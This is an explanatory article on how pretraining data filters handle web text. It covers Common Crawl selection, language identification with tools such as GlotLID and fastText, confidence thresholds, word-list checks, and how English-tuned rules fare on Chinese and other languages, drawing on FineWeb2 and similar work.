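# How pretraining data filters treat non-English web text and spam

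## How web pages become training text and where they are removed

Pretraining data filtering is the automatic selection of the text a language model first learns from. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. A token is a piece of text, from one byte to a whole phrase, that the model treats as one unit. Most of this text comes from web pages, and most open corpora get their pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. Developers discard most of these pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran a sample of the archive through the steps used to build DCLM-Baseline, a widely used English corpus, and 2.1% of the tokens remained.

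A filter is a rule or model used to remove pages considered not worth learning from. A developer chooses a number, a list of words or a set of example texts, and a program applies that choice to billions of pages without anyone reading them. Many of the filters in common use were first built for English, but English accounts for only about 45% of the archive's pages, according to *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024).

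### From crawl to model

Selection begins before any filter runs, because no crawler can fetch the whole web. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.20 billion pages fetched in two weeks from 41.2 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) explains that the crawler chooses what to fetch mainly by harmonic centrality, a score that is high for hosts that other hosts can reach in few links. Poorly connected sites therefore tend to be left out, and no later stage can add them back. Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) puts African languages at 0.057% of archived pages. The archive's language labels cover only 28 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages, so this figure may miss some pages that are labeled as another language.

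Next, a blocklist removes pages based only on their web address, mostly from adult sites and known spam sites. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, the blocklist removed only 0.9% of pages.

Text extraction removes menus, cookie notices and formatting from a page's raw code. *FLUX* (2026) compares two popular extractors and reports that Trafilatura produces cleaner text than Resiliparse but discards more of the text. Many pages contain very little text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) recovered at least 500 characters from 58% of Common Crawl's 194.9 billion page captures.

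Language identification assigns the extracted text a language label and a confidence score. Filters then remove pages with the wrong label or too low a score. For FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. About 40% of all extracted documents passed. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a second corpus, which started from the other 60% and covers more than 1,000 languages. The English share depends a good deal on whether one counts documents or tokens. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, an English filter kept only 28.2% of the tokens. Tokenizers made for English cut other languages into more pieces, which probably explains part of the gap.

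Deduplication works on all the pages together and keeps one from each group of near-copies. The usual method, MinHash, compares short word sequences. FineWeb computes 112 numerical fingerprints from each page's five-word sequences and divides them into 14 buckets of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints match in at least one bucket. If the pages share a fraction *s* of their sequences, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 5% when they share half, 77% when they share three quarters and almost 100% when they share nine tenths.

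Removing duplicates can raise the share of spam in the remaining text. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 crawls in FineWeb, only a tenth of one old crawl survived, and a model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the text they had removed. The surviving pages held more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, apparently because good pages tend to be copied while much of the junk is unique.

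Rule-based filters apply fixed thresholds to countable features of a page. One FineWeb rule drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation; another drops it if at least two thirds of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. FineWeb2 adapts such thresholds to each language. Quality classifiers score how closely a page's whole text resembles text that the designers chose as good. To build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, the team had a large language model grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small model to predict the grades, and kept pages that the small model scored 3 or higher. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

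Toxicity filters use a word list or a classifier to remove hateful, sexual or abusive text. C4, an early English corpus, excludes any page that contains a word on its list. It is often impossible to know how far current developers do the same. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English-language models and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out, but the reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mention none.

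The two remaining stages don't look like filters. One is tokenizer training, which gives each frequent string in a sample of text its own token. It discards no pages, but the strings it picks stay in the vocabulary, including any spam phrases that were frequent enough. The sample need not come from the model's own corpus. *Olmo 3* reuses a tokenizer derived from one of OpenAI's, so its vocabulary reflects another company's filtering.

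Developers decide how many times a model trains on the text that survives filtering. The AI company Reflection reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that English web text supplies 35% of its model's training tokens and multilingual web text 5%. The model trains on the English web text 1.51 times on average and the multilingual text 0.71 times, so it never sees at least 29% of the non-English text that passed every filter.

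The order of these steps varies in practice. FineWeb2 removes duplicates before it applies its rules, and Reflection sets mathematics, code and science aside before it sorts the rest by language. The steps themselves are much the same everywhere. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish model, lists a language check, rules like those used for English corpora, a quality classifier and MinHash deduplication, plus a check for Turkish boilerplate. Reflection began with 100.8 trillion tokens of general English web text. Removing duplicates left 47.0 trillion, rules cut that to 14.9 trillion, and a classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. Reflection gives no such figures for its non-English pages and says only that they went through similar procedures.

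### Measuring a filter

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 pages, 400 of them junk. A filter gives each page a junk score between 0 and 1 and removes pages that score at or above a threshold set by the developer. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes 300 pages, of which 240 are junk and 60 are good. Its precision, the share of removed pages that are junk, is 240/300, or 80%. Its recall, the share of all junk pages that it removes, is 240/400, or 60%. The retention rate, the share of all pages that it keeps, is 70%. At a threshold of 0.8, the same filter might remove 150 pages, 144 of them junk, which would raise precision to 96% but lower recall to 36%.

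Suppose 100 of the 600 good pages are in Chinese, and 50 of the 60 wrongly removed pages are among them. At the 0.5 threshold, the filter still has a precision of 80%, but it has removed half of the good Chinese pages and 2% of the other good pages. Only separate counts for each group would show this, and such counts are scarce. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite *Dolma* (2024), the paper on a large open corpus, as a notable exception, because its developers checked their toxicity filter on several dialects of English.

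Developers estimate a filter's precision and recall on a small sample that people or a stronger model have judged. Reflection reports 89.5% precision and 92.0% recall for a detector of runaway repetition in scanned documents, with false alarms on 0.06% of clean pages. Repetition is easy to agree on, but judging a sample for "low quality" depends on somebody's opinion.

Some pipelines use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, instead of judged samples. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, if four tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product of the probabilities is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if there were four equally likely options for each token. *CCNet* (2019) established this approach by grouping pages by language and perplexity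 score. The multilingual corpus CC-100 then kept only pages with low perplexity under a small language model trained on Wikipedia. This test favours pages that read like Wikipedia, so it may well reject a forum thread in flawless Thai.

### How developers test whether a filter helps

A filter that removes junk accurately may still not improve the model, which might have learned just as well with the junk left in. So developers rely on ablation: they train two otherwise identical models, one with a processing step applied to its data and one without, and compare their benchmark scores. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models of 1.71 billion parameters. They trained two models on each version of the data, using different random samples, to reduce the effect of chance. They scored the models on eight English benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which tests whether a model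 can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, and MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

This method is a much better way to choose filters than guessing from a few pages, because it can show whether a rule's benefit justifies the text it removes. C4's rule of dropping every line without final punctuation gave the largest gain of any single C4 rule on HellaSwag, but it removed around 30% of all tokens. The team left it out and found three rules of its own, which together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

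Benchmark scores are a narrow test of a filter because they can miss losses on text the benchmarks don't cover. The FineWeb-Edu classifier raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions. But models trained on ordinary FineWeb generally had lower (better) perplexity on Reddit posts and on tweets in African American English, a difference the benchmarks would not have detected.

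The benchmark suite is even more limited outside English. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues tested candidate benchmarks in nine languages and kept 84 of 197, choosing those on which small models improve steadily and with little noise. These criteria are reasonable for comparing datasets with little compute, but Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not select for cultural fit and that their tasks do not measure bias or diversity. The benchmarks can also miss the loss of regional variety. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese, criticizes multilingual datasets for blurring regional variants. A filter could delete most pages from Portugal without lowering the model's score on a test in Brazilian Portuguese. And because these benchmarks mark answers right or wrong, developers can learn very little from them about which values or political views a model will express.

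Whether a filter appears to help may also depend on the size of the test models. In experiments on a pool of 670 million tokens, Mohri and colleagues found that models with at least 330 million parameters did best with no filter, given enough training. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of reaching that point. A developer who tests only small models in short runs could therefore adopt a filter that would make a larger model worse.

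### Four reasons for removing a page

Wrong language, low quality, spam and toxicity are separate problems, and a page can have any one of them without the others. *From Data to Device* (2026), a paper on a German-first model for phones, lists non-target languages, low-information text and profanity as separate things to remove.

Whether a page is in the wrong language depends on the corpus being built. A well-written French essay is unsuitable for an English-only corpus but would be valuable in a French one.

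In practice, a low quality label is a prediction about a page. Ostendorff defines quality as a page's usefulness for pretraining as predicted by a classifier, and adds that this is only a proxy for benchmark performance. *Dolma* calls the criteria behind quality filters "inherently ideological". Classifiers can also disagree with people's judgments of quality. Reflection tested two popular ones on a small set of hard cases that its staff had labelled good or bad. The DCLM classifier had a 65% chance of ranking a good page above a bad one and the FineWeb-Edu classifier had a 52% chance, compared with 50% for random guessing. One response is to rely mostly on rules, although these carry assumptions too. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a Chinese-English model, describes cleaning most of the corpus with rules to avoid bias from models.

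Search-engine spam is defined by its purpose. It consists of pages or inserted passages meant to raise a site's search ranking rather than to be read. Other filters are likely to miss it when it is grammatical, polite and in the right language. *Olmo 3* targets spam with blocked addresses and a list of common spam phrases, but the list only helps in languages whose phrases it includes. Toxicity depends on what a text says or which words it uses, so a careful history of a massacre can trigger a toxicity filter and still get a top score from a quality classifier.

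Filters often do one of these jobs under the name of another. Many English pipelines require at least two occurrences of words such as "the", "of" and "with". The rule is there to catch gibberish and keyword lists, so it counts as a quality filter, but it also removes nearly every page in Chinese. *Olmo 3* gives a page count for each step, and the effect is visible there on a grand scale. Its developers started with 252.6 billion pages and applied these steps in order:

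| Step | Pages removed (billions) | Share of starting pages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked addresses | 2.3 | 0.9% |
| Too short or too long | 103.4 | 40.4% |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 56.5 | 22.1% |
| Repetition within the page | 32.1 | 12.5% |
| Clean-up of individual lines | 7.1 | 2.8% |
| Not English | 6.2 | 2.4% |
| Questionable sentences | 9.3 | 3.7% |

The language filter runs late because it is slow, and it removed only 6.2 billion pages. If 55% of the starting pages were not in English, as in the archive generally, there were about 139 billion non-English pages, and earlier steps must have removed more than 130 billion of them for reasons such as being too short. On the same assumption, roughly 40% of the English pages passed those earlier steps, compared with fewer than 5% of the non-English pages. These figures are estimates from averages, because *Olmo 3* does not break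 its counts down by language, but a few points of error would not close the gap. The early removals do not harm an English model, which would exclude those pages anyway. A developer who used the same rules for a Chinese or Arabic corpus could lose most of it before any language filter ran.

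## Deciding which language a page is written in

Developers building a multilingual corpus have to identify each page's language early, because the thresholds of later filters depend on it. A Kurdish page mislabeled as Turkish goes through filters tuned for Turkish and, if it passes, counts as Turkish data.

### From letters to a label

Most language identification tools rely on character n-grams, which are short sequences of letters. The sequence "sch" is common in German and rare in Spanish, and a page of text contains hundreds of such clues. The simplest tools compare a page's three-letter sequences with a frequency profile for each language.

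The most popular design is fastText. During training, the program learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each word and each short character sequence. To label a page, it averages the vectors of everything on the page into a single vector *h*. Each language *k* has its own vector of weights *w*ₖ, and multiplying the two gives that language's score, *z*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h*. The program then turns the scores into probabilities:

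*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … + e^(*z*ₙ))

The language with the highest probability becomes the label, and its probability is the confidence score. Suppose a tool has three labels and a page scores 4 for Indonesian, 2 for Javanese and 1 for English. The confidence for Indonesian is 84%. If the tool also had a label for Malay, a close relative of Indonesian, and the page scored 3.5 for it, the confidence for Indonesian would fall to 56%, although the page is the same and the label is still right. A confidence score therefore depends partly on which other languages are on the list.

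Larger neural networks can also identify a page's language, but Penedo and colleagues consider them too slow and expensive for a whole crawl. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) timed several tools on a laptop chip. GlotLID, which uses fastText, labelled about 3,100 texts a second. AfroLID, a transformer (the type of network behind large language models), labelled 66, though it would run faster on a graphics card.

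### Languages without a label

A tool's probabilities always add up to 100% across its labels, so a page in a language with no label still gets one, usually that of a similar-looking language. The page is dropped if the confidence is below the threshold and otherwise ends up in the other language's corpus. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) found both related and unrelated languages mixed up in this way in mC4, a multilingual corpus. Much of the text labeled Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, was Kinyarwanda, from Rwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, from Ghana.

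A longer list of labels reduces such errors. These are the tools behind several widely used corpora, with the counts that Penedo and colleagues give:

| Tool | Languages | Design | Corpora that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD3 | 107 | Small neural network on character n-grams | mC4 |
| FT176 | 176 | fastText | CC-100, CulturaX, FineWeb |
| OpenLID | 193 | fastText | HPLT2 |
| GlotLID | 1,880 | fastText | FineWeb2 |

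GlotLID covers more languages than the nine common tools listed in *GlotCC* (2024), each of which covers at most 218. It also has separate labels for different scripts, for scripts it doesn't support, and for junk such as text decoded with the wrong character encoding, so junk and pages in unsupported scripts need not be labeled as a real language.

A language classifier with more labels doesn't necessarily produce better training data. For each of nine languages, Penedo and colleagues trained one model on the pages that FT176 assigned to the language and another on the pages that GlotLID assigned to it. The models trained on GlotLID's pages were better in the languages with more data and slightly worse in those with less. They chose GlotLID for its coverage, which seems reasonable because FT176 has no labels for the other 1,700 languages.

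### Why small languages fill up with other languages

Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, of which 10,000 are in some small language. A language identification tool finds all 10,000 but also gives the same label to 0.01% of the other pages, or about 100,000. The resulting corpus has about 110,000 pages, and only about 9% of them are in the right language.

In general, if *x* is the language's true share of the crawl, *r* is the tool's recall and *f* is its false positive rate (the share of other pages that wrongly get this label), then:

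precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

The same tool would have a precision of 99.99% on a test set where half the texts are in the small language. For English, which makes up about 45% of the crawl, the same error rate would add 55,000 non-English pages to 450 million English ones, too few to notice.

The 0.01% in this example is close to measured rates. In tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GlotLID's false positive rate averaged 0.006% over 1,351 languages. At that rate, the small language would still receive 60,000 wrong pages, and precision would be 14%. The rate also varies widely between languages, and a language with a large close relative can receive far more wrong pages than one unlike any large language. Penedo and colleagues report that other languages sometimes make up more than 90% of such a language's corpus.

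Contaminated training data can also make a classifier confuse languages that are not closely related. Dagbani is a language of northern Ghana with about a million native speakers. After language identification, FineWeb2 had 2 terabytes of text labeled Dagbani, not far below the 2.42 terabytes of Mandarin in the finished corpus. Most of the text labeled Dagbani was English and German. A later check for common Dagbani words removed very little, because the word list was full of English words. The team had drawn the list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had copied many English articles to translate later. Once the team had cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the check removed more than 99% of the text labeled Dagbani. Classifiers often train on Wikipedia too, and Penedo and colleagues suspect that this is why English pages got the label.

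### Choosing a confidence threshold

Filters usually guard against wrong labels by removing pages whose language label has low confidence. mC4 required 70% confidence for every language, and CC-100 required 50%. In the Indonesian example above, adding Malay to the list would have pushed a good page below mC4's threshold but not below CC-100's. A fixed threshold therefore tends to remove more good pages in languages with close relatives.

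FineWeb2 sets a separate threshold for each language, using the confidence scores of all pages with that label:

threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

If a language's scores have a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold is 0.85. If the median is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.25, the subtraction gives 0.15, so the threshold is the rule's minimum of 0.3.

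Penedo and colleagues tested the rule with ablations at various thresholds. These are the results, with average benchmark scores, for five of the nine languages:

| Language | Threshold from the rule | Best range in the tests | Score with no threshold | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.88 | 0.88–0.90 | 14.9% | 16.1% |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.80 and above | 12.0% | 12.7% |
| Swahili | 0.30 | 0.19–0.54 | 8.8% | 11.6% |
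| Chinese | 0.74 | 0.90–0.94 | 14.4% | 15.1% |
| Hindi | 0.68 | 0.48–0.56 | 9.7% | 9.8% |

Arabic and Russian benefit from a high threshold, which removes little data because the classifier gives most of their pages high confidence scores. A threshold of 0.9 removed only 5.4% of the Arabic data. For Swahili, even a threshold of 0.3 removed 64%, and the model improved, which means much of the text labeled Swahili was probably not useful Swahili. mC4's threshold of 0.7 would have removed more.

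The rule's thresholds were in or right next to the best range for seven of the nine languages. The rule was too lenient for Chinese and too strict for Hindi, though for Hindi hardly any threshold beat having none. I would not read much into the smaller differences. Turkish scores, for example, fell from 10.9% with no threshold to 9.3% and then rose to 11.5% as the threshold increased, which looks more like noise than a real pattern. There is a strong case for varying the threshold by language, but a weaker one for using this exact formula.

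### Words found in only one language

A confidence threshold can't remove pages that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, so FineWeb2 also filters small languages using lists of words distinctive to each one. A word's affinity to a language is its count in that language's reference texts divided by its count in the reference texts of all languages. A word that occurs 900 times in one language and 100 times in all the others has an affinity of 0.9 to the first. Words with an affinity above 0.85 go on the language's list, and the filter removes any page that contains none of them.

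Penedo and colleagues first used the lists to measure contamination, by checking 10,000 random documents per language. In roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained no distinctive word. They then applied the filter to those languages and asked native speakers to judge 2,000 documents in each of three:

| Language | Precision before | Precision after | Share of true pages kept |
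|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.75% | 4.14% | 88.6% |

The filter helps, and it removes few pages that are in the target language. But nearly three quarters of the remaining Gilaki pages are in another language, and precision for Moroccan Arabic barely improved. The published corpus has 2.37 million documents labeled as Moroccan Arabic. If the audited precision holds for all of them, only about 98,000 are in Moroccan Arabic.

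Even correctly labelled text can come from a very narrow range of sources. FineWeb2 has 1,868 language-script pairs, where a pair is one language in one writing system. In 1,320 of them, or about 70%, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible. Many pairs also have very little text, with only 1,226 having more than 100 documents.

Penedo and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that many languages have little other text online. The second is that Bible translations are often the only clean text for training a classifier. A classifier trained on scripture may well miss a football forum in the same language. It is hard to tell how much each factor contributes, because finding the missing forums would require a classifier that recognises them.

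### What speakers find when they check

In the best-known audit of web corpora, now several years old, Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check 205 language-specific corpora from five public collections, usually 100 lines per corpus. Fifteen corpora had no correct sentences, and fewer than half of the sentences were usable in 87 corpora. In mC4, an average of 16% of sentences per language were in the wrong language.

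Weighting mC4's languages by size reduces that 16% to 2.3%, which helps explain why so few people had noticed. Most of the text was in a few large languages, where its quality was near perfect. The audit focused on the smallest corpora, and volunteers judged some languages they didn't speak, so its figures are rough and don't describe the average corpus. It did show that checking is quick, since a volunteer needed between two minutes and two hours for 100 lines.

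Refiltering the bad corpora was less successful. Kreutzer and colleagues applied a stronger classifier to the noisy parts of one collection, which raised median precision from 14% to 44% but cut recall by 77.5%. *MC²* (2023) found similar contamination in the Uyghur portion of earlier web corpora, where 16% of the data was Kazakh or Arabic.

A newer test suggests that the tools still struggle with ordinary web text. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, label Common Crawl text in languages they knew, which produced 373,230 lines in 109 languages. The team ran eight tools on these lines and measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. For the languages it covers, GlotLID scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences and 93.0 on Bible text, but 68.6 on the web lines. CLD2, an older tool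 that covers fewer of the languages, had the best score on the web lines, at 79.3.

Part of this drop probably comes from the labels. Some lines have the general code for Arabic or Chinese and others a more specific one, and the scoring doesn't treat the two as equivalent. The human labels also contain mistakes. In one of the published GlotLID "errors", the benchmark labels a headline as Uzbek and GlotLID labels it as Uyghur, but the text appears to be Uyghur in Latin letters. But the volunteers only saw pages that existing tools had already assigned to some language, so the test leaves out the pages those tools miss altogether.

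General-purpose language models were no better at identifying languages. On a smaller sample drawn from all the test sets, OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, came close to GlotLID in 76 widely supported languages (91.8 against 93.5) but was far behind in African languages (66.6 against 90.6). Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but the cost of running them on billions of pages would still be an obstacle.

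### Dialects, creoles and mixed pages

Tools often label Cantonese, which has about 85 million speakers, as Mandarin or simply "Chinese". The two share most of their characters but differ in everyday words such as "now", which is 而家 in Cantonese and 現在 in Mandarin. A Cantonese speaker can easily tell them apart in writing, according to the Canadian contribution to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). In *Machine Translation Evaluation Benchmark for Wu Chinese* (2024), classifiers with too little training data tended to label both Cantonese and Wu, the group of varieties that includes Shanghainese, as Mandarin.

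Common Crawl's language label identifies a page only as Chinese, so in *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a second detector, built for Cantonese, on the pages in traditional characters. After cleaning, they had 477,298 unique documents from 111 crawls over thirteen years, compared with 636 million Mandarin documents in FineWeb2.

Better detection would not close that gap. Cheng and colleagues explain that people in Hong Kong mostly use a Mandarin-based standard for formal writing, and many regard written Cantonese as informal or vulgar. Their count also leaves out Wikipedia and the popular forum LIHKG, which they could get more reliably elsewhere. The difference between spoken and written language can mislead people as well as software. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) found that the "Hong Kong Cantonese" text in FLEURS, a well-known speech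 dataset, was almost entirely standard written Chinese and included no Cantonese.

Arabic is hard to label partly because its dialects overlap with Modern Standard Arabic, and many sentences could belong to either. In *CommonLID*, volunteers gave 2,043 lines exactly two different labels, and for 1,218 of these both labels were kinds of Arabic. A tool that must choose one label for such a line will be wrong in somebody's view. This ambiguity doesn't justify the 4% precision for Moroccan Arabic, which is based on native speakers' judgments. Penedo and colleagues blame training data that represents the dialect poorly.

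Creoles and pidgins that draw most of their vocabulary from a large language are hard to tell apart from it. Nigerian Pidgin shares so many words with English that few are distinctive, and FineWeb2's word list for it was too short to be reliable. FineWeb2 therefore kept pages that failed the word test if their addresses contained a term such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng". This rule recovers pages from the BBC's Pidgin service, but not from a Pidgin blog with an unrelated address, and it can readmit English pages from Nigerian sites.

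There is little direct evidence on how well language identification tools handle creoles. *CommonLID* has 1,139 lines in four French-based creoles but only two lines in Nigerian Pidgin. It exempted Pidgin from its English filter because the filter wrongly removed too much of it. The tools also do worse on social media text and non-standard varieties within English, which is one way an English filter can lose English pages from Asia.

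A system that gives each page one label handles mixed-language pages poorly. If a page is half Spanish and half Guarani, a fastText classifier averages the two halves and may give each language a probability near 50%. mC4's threshold would then remove the page, even if both halves were well written. With a lower threshold, the whole page, including the half in the other language, would go into one language's corpus.

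Labelling each line separately can help. The audit by Kreutzer and colleagues found that an average of 6% of sentences were in the wrong language in OSCAR, which was labelled line by line, compared with 16% in mC4, which was labelled by whole document. The two corpora also used different classifiers, so the labelling method may not explain the whole difference. A classifier also has less text to go on when it labels a single line. For example, GlotLID labelled a line of Uzbek birthday greetings, with a few Russian words from the website's menu, as Hausa.

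## Rule-based quality filters outside English

Once a page has a language label, rule-based filters check whether its text looks like normal writing. Most of the rules in use come from three English projects, C4, Gopher and FineWeb. C4 contributed the rule that a line must end in punctuation. Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021, contributed limits on page length, word length, symbols and repetition, and the requirement that a page contain a few very common words. FineWeb added limits on short lines and on text in duplicate lines, and a looser punctuation rule that applies to the page as a whole.

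These rules take little compute because a program only has to count things. But most of them count words or look for punctuation marks, and neither method works the same way in every writing system.

### One Chinese paragraph under English rules

Here is an ordinary paragraph in Chinese:

昨天下午下了一场大雨，我没带伞，只好在车站等了半个小时。雨停以后，我去市场买了蔬菜和水果。

In English, the passage reads, "It rained heavily yesterday afternoon, and I had no umbrella, so I had to wait at the station for half an hour. When the rain stopped, I went to the market and bought vegetables and fruit."

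The Chinese version has 40 characters, five punctuation marks and no spaces. On a page of ten such paragraphs, each on its own line, a program that splits text at spaces will count ten words of 45 characters each. A program that can find Chinese words will count 300, averaging 1.3 characters each, compared with 4.1 letters per word in the English version.

| Rule | Removes a page if | Splitting at spaces | With correct words |
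|---|---|---|---|
| Page length (Gopher) | It has fewer than 50 words | Removed | Kept |
| Word length (Gopher) | The average is outside a range, say 3 to 10 characters | Removed | Removed |
| Common words (Gopher) | It has fewer than two words from an English list | Removed | Removed |
| Symbols (Gopher) | It has more than one symbol per ten words | Removed if it has two hash signs | Kept |
| Line endings (C4, FineWeb) | Too few lines end in an English punctuation mark | Removed | Removed |
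| Repeated phrases (Gopher) | A few phrases make up too much of the text | Kept, however repetitive | Works much as in English |

Correct word boundaries fix the document-length and symbol rules but not the others. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, so an English minimum for word length rejects almost all Chinese text. The Chinese full stop (。) is a different character from the English one, so a rule that accepts only English punctuation treats every line as unfinished. Thai, which also has no spaces between words, is harder because its sentences usually end without any mark, so adding marks to the rule would not help.

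The repetition rules have the opposite problem and let repetitive text through. If a whole paragraph counts as one word, the filter finds no repeated phrases in it, so a paragraph that repeats a slogan twenty times will pass. Counting duplicate lines is safer because it doesn't require word boundaries.

FineWeb's limit on lines shorter than 30 characters has a different problem, which is that Chinese needs fewer characters to express the same thing. If the two sentences above stood on separate lines, the Chinese lines would have 28 and 17 characters and both would count as short, while the English lines would have 111 and 76.

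### Finding the words

Programs that divide unspaced text into words are called segmenters or word tokenizers, and are separate from the tokenizers that supply a language model's vocabulary. Looking words up in a dictionary is not enough, because the same characters can often be divided in several ways. The phrase 研究生命起源 means "to study the origin of life", but its first three characters also spell "graduate student". A segmenter has to use the rest of the phrase to choose the right division.

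For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues collected existing segmenters, such as PyThaiNLP for Thai and Botok for Tibetan. Many languages have none, so the team gave these a proxy tokenizer, meaning one built for another language, usually a relative. The procedure uses a family tree of languages:

1. Place each existing segmenter at its own language.
2. Move up the tree. Each branch takes one segmenter per script from the languages below it, choosing the language with the most data.
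3. Move back down. Each language without a segmenter takes the one from the nearest branch above it.

Sicilian, for example, gets the segmenter of a related language, Italian. The search for a relative stops below the root of the family tree, because languages from different main branches can be as different as Italian and Armenian. If no suitable relative has a segmenter, languages in Latin or Cyrillic script get a general multilingual one, and languages in other scripts get the one for the largest language in the same script.

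A word segmenter borrowed from another language will make mistakes. Cantonese, for example, would presumably get one made for Mandarin, which may split everyday Cantonese words in the wrong places. But FineWeb2 uses the same segmenter to measure what is normal in a language and to filter its pages, so a consistent mistake affects both steps and partly cancels out.

The team also replaced Gopher's eight common English words with a list for each language, drawn mostly from Wikipedia. Each list includes every word above a certain frequency rather than a fixed number of words, because German uses "der", "die" and "das" where English uses only "the". A page must contain at least two listed words to pass. The Chinese paragraph should pass easily, because 了, 在 and 和 are among the most common words in written Chinese.

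### Five ways to choose a threshold

FineWeb2 keeps some limits the same in every language. A page must have 50 to 100,000 words, for example, and no more than 10% of its characters may be in duplicate lines. Other limits vary by language, including those on word length, line-ending punctuation, the number of lines per word and repeated phrases. For these, Penedo and colleagues compared five methods of turning an English threshold *t* into one for another language:

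- **English** uses *t* unchanged.
- **MeanStd** keeps the threshold equally far from the average, measured in standard deviations: μ + σ × (*t* − μₑ)/σₑ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in the new language, and μₑ and σₑ are those in English.
- **Quantile** removes the same share of reference text as *t* removes in English.
- **10Tail** removes the most extreme 10% of the reference text.
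- **MedianRatio** multiplies *t* by the ratio of the two medians: *t* × *m*/*m*ₑ.

This example uses invented numbers for a filter that removes pages whose average word length is below a minimum. The English minimum is 3 characters, which removes 1% of English text. Average word length has a mean of 5 characters and a standard deviation of 0.8 across English pages, and a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.16 across Chinese pages. The median equals the mean in both languages.

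| Method | Calculation | Chinese minimum | Paragraph above (1.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 3 | Removed |
| MeanStd | 1.6 + 0.16 × (3 − 5)/0.8 | 1.2 | Kept |
| Quantile | Lowest 1% of Chinese text | About 1.2 | Kept |
| 10Tail | Lowest 10% of Chinese text | About 1.4 | Removed |
| MedianRatio | 3 × 1.6/5 | 0.96 | Kept |

MedianRatio removes no text here, despite looking reasonable, because no word is shorter than one character. 10Tail always removes a tenth of the reference text, even if all of it is good.

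The choice of reference text also matters. Penedo and colleagues tried both Wikipedia and the crawled pages. A limit that removes 10% of Wikipedia can remove a far larger share of web pages, which are less uniform.

### The threshold experiment

The team tested these methods on three groups of rules in nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. They trained 207 models, each on 29 billion tokens in a single language, and ranked the methods by average benchmark score. They skipped any combination of method and rule group in which a single rule removed more than 75% of some language's data, or in which the rules removed nothing. This excluded the English thresholds from two of the three groups.

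| Group of rules | Options ranked | Average rank with no filter | Best method | Its average rank | Data it removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 8 | 7.00 | 10Tail on Wikipedia | 3.00 | 40% |
| Gopher quality | 8 | 6.33 | Quantile on Wikipedia | 3.22 | 47% |
| Gopher repetition | 7 | 6.22 | MeanStd on crawled pages | 2.22 | 26% |

These results are good evidence that filtering helps. If eight options were equally good, each would have an average rank of about 4.5 over nine languages, and chance would typically move it by about 0.8. Using no filter ranked much worse than 4.5 in both groups of eight, and did similarly badly in the group of seven.

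The evidence for each winning method is weaker. 10Tail led the runner-up by 0.56 and Quantile led by 0.67, and both leads could easily be luck. MeanStd had a larger lead of 1.11. English thresholds were usable only for the repetition rules, where their average rank of 4.22 was better than no filter (6.22) but worse than all five adapted versions (2.22 to 4.11).

The removal rates in the table are averages over the nine languages. In the paper's appendix, a language-confidence threshold of 0.68 removes 15% of the Chinese data, 0.81 removes 20% and 0.94 removes 30%, so FineWeb2's threshold of 0.74 removes between 15% and 20%. The paper doesn't report how much Chinese data the quality rules remove, but the team published the corpus as it stood before filtering, so others could calculate it.

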